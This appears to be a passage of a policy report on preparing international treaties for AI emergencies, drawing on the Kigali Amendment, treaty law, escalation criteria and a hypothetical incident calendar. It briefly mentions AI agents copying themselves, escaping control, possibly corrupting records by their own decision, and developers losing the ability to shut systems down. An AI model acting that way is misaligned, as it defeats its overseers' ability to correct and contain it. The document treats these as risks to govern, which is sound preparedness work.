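Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the agreement was relatively quick because a US-led draft had been ready for years.

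An early draft did not bring quick agreement on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Micronesia, Mauritius and Morocco first proposed the amendment in 2009, according to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute. IISD (2009), which reports on environmental negotiations, dates the island states' proposal to 3 May. The United States, Canada and Mexico followed in September with a draft they called a clarification or supplement to it. States adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, seven years and five months after the island states' proposal, and no disaster had prompted them.

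UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009) includes the North American draft. The draft has complete articles but only a placeholder for the preamble, and many dates and percentages are in square brackets, which usually means they are open to negotiation. The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Subject | North American draft, 2009 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
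|---|---|---|
| Method | Gradual cuts, with each gas weighted by its warming effect | The same |
| First cuts in most developed countries | 2013 | 2019 |
| Final level in most developed countries | 15% of past use, in 2033 | 15% of past use, in 2036 |
| Developing countries | One timetable, starting in 2016 | Two timetables, with a freeze in 2024 or 2028 |
| Ratifications needed | 20, or 70 for the ban on trade with outsiders | The same |

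The method and the legal machinery survived, while nearly every date changed.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) suggests why the talks took so long. By 2016 delegates had four rival proposals, from North America, the island states, India and the European Union. Technical advisers estimated that the North American timetable for developing countries would cost the Protocol's fund $3.4–5.3 billion by 2050, and the Indian one $9.3–14.2 billion. Countries with very hot climates also worried about finding substitutes that worked in the heat.

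The early draft probably helped most at the end of the negotiation. In November 2015 the parties agreed on a plan to finish within a year, and they finished in eleven months. A ready draft can therefore shorten the last stage, but governments still have to decide who will pay.

### Drafting in order

Drafters should start with a narrow purpose. The emergencies that Wilkinson and colleagues describe range from engineered pathogens to autonomous weapons that misidentify their targets, and no short text could deal with all of them. A workable purpose would be to stop an AI system that is disrupting services in more than one country and to find out why. Separate modules could cover other emergencies, using the same contact points and final clauses.

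Technical experts should then agree on definitions, because every later clause depends on them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses "AI incident" only for an event that causes actual harm, and "hazard" for one that plausibly could. Under California's SB 53, AI must have "materially" contributed to the harm, while the EU's AI Act also covers indirect causes. A company might therefore have to report an event in the EU but not in California. Experts can find such differences by applying each definition to past incidents.

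Next, the drafters should write the core duties, which should be few and cover what governments do in an emergency, not how companies build AI. The drafters should also ask government lawyers whether they would accept each duty as binding. The nuclear guidelines of 1984 seemed uncontroversial until governments had to turn them into law and demanded opt-outs.

Disputed numbers can go into annexes, which the parties can revise more easily than the main text, for instance through tacit acceptance. But an unfinished annex can hold up the whole agreement, as happened in the pandemic talks. Each blank should therefore have a default value that applies if delegates cannot agree on another.

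The draft also needs to name a depositary, which keeps the original text, receives ratifications and announces when the treaty takes effect. The 1963 test ban treaty named three depositaries, the American, British and Soviet governments, so a country that one of them did not recognise could sign in another's capital. The United States and China could share the role for an AI treaty.

Choosing a convener is harder. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's digital technology office could prepare protocols for cross-border AI incidents, but the United States might object to a UN body. The organisation founded in Shanghai in July would have a similar problem. The draft could name a preferred convener and allow any three states to call a meeting if the convener has not done so within ten days.

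Finally, officials should rehearse for a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis beforehand, which requires few resources. It also recommends a shared library of scenarios. Allies can exchange scenarios more easily than intelligence reports because scenarios describe threats without revealing secrets.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, tests whether each has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A useful exercise would have officials apply the draft text. If two teams reach different decisions from the same clause, the drafters can rewrite it before an incident.

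### Legal devices that save time

A framework convention lets governments create institutions and procedures before they agree on burdensome duties, as they did for the ozone layer. For AI, a framework could set up the contact points, the technical team and the rules for calling a conference. A protocol could then add duties after an incident. Governments might never write the protocol, even after an incident, so the framework should contain at least the duties needed in the first few days after one.

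Provisional application can put a treaty into effect between signature and entry into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 let each state declare that it would apply the treaty provisionally, and the Kigali Amendment has a similar clause.

Provisional application has worked in an emergency. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it provisionally. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria.

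Provisional application can also be expensive. Russia signed an energy treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because they found that it had been applying the treaty provisionally. A cautious government will want to know exactly which clauses it is accepting provisionally, so a draft AI agreement should list them.

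If a treaty needs only a few ratifications to enter into force, slow governments can't delay the rest. The first treaties after Chernobyl needed only three states. But if five countries without major AI companies brought a treaty into force, it would do little to control an American or Chinese model. The Kigali Amendment offers a compromise. It required 20 ratifications for its main duties to take effect and 70 for its restrictions on trade with countries that hadn't joined. In an AI treaty, the duties on warning and assistance could take effect once five states had joined, and any burdensome restrictions only after both the United States and China had.

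Executive agreements avoid delays in the legislature. An American president normally needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, but can make some binding agreements alone, under the Constitution or an existing law. The Senate did not approve the Kigali Amendment until September 2022, almost six years after its adoption, but the hotline memorandum of 1963 took effect on the day negotiators signed it.

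The drawback of an executive agreement is that a later president can easily reverse it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016 and has since left it twice. An executive agreement also cannot give the government any power over AI companies that American law does not already provide. For the government to be able to suspend a dangerous AI service quickly, Congress would have to pass a law allowing it before the emergency.

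### Duties that begin with a defined event

Governments can also accept a duty now that applies only if a particular event occurs. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest "red lines" for AI that would trigger agreed protocols if crossed. The International Health Regulations already work partly this way, since governments must report any case of smallpox without first judging how serious it is.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response:

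1. **Cause.** Was AI a cause? If the evidence is weak, officials keep the case open while they investigate.
2. **Scope.** Do the rules cover this kind of system? The proposal excludes none, not even military AI.
3. **Immediate danger.** Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down?
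4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, officials assess their combined harm.
5. **Severity.** Has the harm reached either of the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident, or warning those exposed, require other countries?
7. **Permanent harm.** Will lasting damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrow escape revealed a fault that other developers may share?

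A government refers a case to other governments immediately if any answer under the third criterion is "yes". If none is, a "yes" under the fifth, sixth or seventh criterion has the same effect. A near miss produces an alert, which informs other governments without calling on them to act.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and variations of them, and found that rules requiring confirmed harm often fail. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model, but it cannot see what the thief does next. SB 53 generally counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, by which time the best chance to respond may have passed.

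They also recommend assuming the worst permanent damage that fits the first reports, and lowering the estimate later if the facts allow. For example, a company can quickly block a source of poisoned training data, but the model that learned from it may need complete retraining. Officials who assume too early that a problem is reversible may lose their chance to limit it.

Under these criteria, the July break-in would have required immediate escalation if OpenAI could not confirm that it could stop its agents. Otherwise, the break-in would probably have led to an alert, since the known harm was limited.

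The process is weakest where it relies on the developer to answer the questions. The developer usually has the best evidence but also the most to lose, and no single company can see a pattern across several companies. A treaty should therefore let an affected country start the process too.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose duties that would begin earlier, when testing shows that a model has a dangerous ability. They first published the proposal in November 2025 and addressed it to Chinese regulators, not treaty negotiators. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

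Their main proposal is to require each frontier developer to have a safety policy. The policy would say which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what protections it must then add. Zhang and colleagues fit their proposals into the four phases of China's emergency law:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Companies set thresholds and protections, and open reporting channels to the authorities.
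- **Monitoring and early warning.** Companies test models regularly and watch for suspicious use. Computing providers look for AI that is copying itself.
- **Response and rescue.** Companies restrict or suspend dangerous models and report the incident.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff practise with past incidents.

Some companies have already made similar promises, but their record supports Zhang and colleagues' case for legal duties. Eight of 20 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

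One treaty could use both kinds of trigger. Companies would have to have a shutdown plan and a contact officer if their models reached a certain level of ability, and governments would have to use them if an incident occurred.

### A calendar for one incident

Suppose an AI agent manages stock and records for hospitals, ports and payment companies in six countries. After an update, it begins corrupting the records. The developer can stop the copies on its own servers, but customers abroad run other copies. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a decision by the agent. The scale is realistic, because in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

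Suppose also that 15 governments, including these six, have already made an executive agreement that covers emergency contacts, warnings and technical help. They also have a draft treaty ready, which nobody has signed. It has clauses on notification, containment, evidence, assistance and temporary restrictions, and rules on how the treaty starts and ends. The calendar below is invented.

| When | Action | Settled beforehand | Left blank | Who decides |
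|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Warn the other governments | Contacts, form and a 24-hour deadline | The facts | The developer's home government, or any affected one |
| Days 2–3 | Isolate the agent and save the evidence | Who may order a suspension, and a 14-day limit | Which versions to suspend | Each government, under its own law |
| Days 4–14 | Send technical teams | Costs, legal protection and access to logs | Team members | The country that asks for help |
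| By day 30 | Publish first findings and call a conference | The convener and the draft treaty | The conference date and the modules to use | The convener, after consulting governments |
| Months 2–4 | Complete the treaty | Definitions, core duties and default numbers | The systems covered and the length of restrictions | Government delegations |
| Month 5 | Adopt, sign and begin provisional application | The list of clauses that apply at once | Which states sign | Ministers |
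| Month 6 | Bring the treaty into force | A threshold of five states | Which states ratify first | Governments and, where required, legislatures |

In the first three days the treaty has no legal force, so governments depend on the executive agreement and their own laws. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend national emergency powers with defined triggers. Officials could then demand data from companies, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments without waiting for new legislation.

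This case would probably meet the third Gomez criterion for referral to other countries on day 1, because the developer cannot confirm that it can stop every copy. The spread across borders would be enough by itself.

A complete shutdown might harm patients if hospitals have no other way to find their records. The containment clause should therefore allow officials to restore an earlier version of the agent or disconnect it from critical systems instead. Health ministries should make that decision for their own hospitals, since the developer's government cannot judge the risk to patients abroad.

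In the first month, investigators should focus on what happened inside the software, not on who was to blame. The evidence clause would require the developer to keep logs and a copy of the faulty version and give the joint team supervised access. If the team is still divided on day 30, it should publish what it agrees on and list the competing explanations.

The conference could finish the parts on warning and assistance and leave rules on how companies build and test agents to a later protocol. If delegates cannot agree by month 4 on how long governments may restrict similar agents, the default of 90 days would apply, so the dispute would not delay the treaty.

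This schedule roughly matches the pace of the first Chernobyl conventions, so it is possible but optimistic. If the United States or China refused to sign, the others could still bring the treaty into force. They would share warnings and technical teams, but would have little control over copies in the country that stayed out.

### What can go wrong, and the safeguards

A draft needs regular review because it goes out of date. The North American proposal of 2009 assumed that developed countries would start cutting HFCs in 2013, and measured the cuts against use in 2004–2006. In 2015, after criticism from other countries, the three North American governments revised it, using 2011–2013 as the main baseline for developing countries (US EPA, 2016). AI changes much faster than refrigeration, so officials should review an AI draft every six months, and also at the agreed "signposts" that *Capability-Based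 Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends. The first escape of a new kind of agent would be one such signpost. If nobody has reviewed the text for a year, the convener should have to tell delegates before they use it.

Delegates may also use a text written for a different kind of incident. A draft about runaway AI agents would be a poor response to a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, but tired ministers might adopt it because it was available. Before the conference opens, the technical team should state in writing which modules of the draft address the known causes and which do not. Delegates could overrule the team, but they would have to explain why.

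Thresholds can also be too low, and governments that receive many false alarms might soon stop responding quickly. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025. Suppose that four of them needed an international response, and that a trigger caught all four but also went off for 5 per cent of the others. Governments would receive about 22 alarms, of which 18 were false.

Keeping alerts separate from calls to act, as Gomez and colleagues do, is better than raising every threshold, which would cause officials to miss some real emergencies. For most incidents, a technical team could check the evidence within a day before anyone contacts a minister. Reports of the three immediate dangers should skip this check, since a false alarm about a stolen model does much less harm than a day's delay in responding to a real theft. Each year the parties should publish the number of false and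 missed alarms and adjust the annex.

States that had no part in drafting a text may reject it, or may be harmed by an incident without having had a right to a warning. Reluctant countries accepted the Kigali Amendment partly because it gave them more time. IISD (2016) reports that most developing countries agreed to freeze their HFC use in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states got until 2028.

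An AI agreement could give poorer countries extra time to set up a 24-hour contact point, and money for it from a fund like the Montreal Protocol's. Any state should be able to comment on the draft and join later. Members should warn affected countries that have not joined, because a failing AI system can spread through those countries too.

The last danger is that emergency powers become permanent. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and public scrutiny to limit them, and each power should also have an expiry date. In the calendar above, a suspension ends after 14 days unless a government renews it and publishes its reasons.

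Even an expiry date can fail to end emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and moved several of its powers into ordinary law when it ended in 2017. An AI treaty should therefore require a government that wants to keep an emergency power to get a new law passed, after an independent review of how officials used the power. The treaty should also forbid officials from using data they collected during the emergency for any other purpose, and set a date for deleting it.
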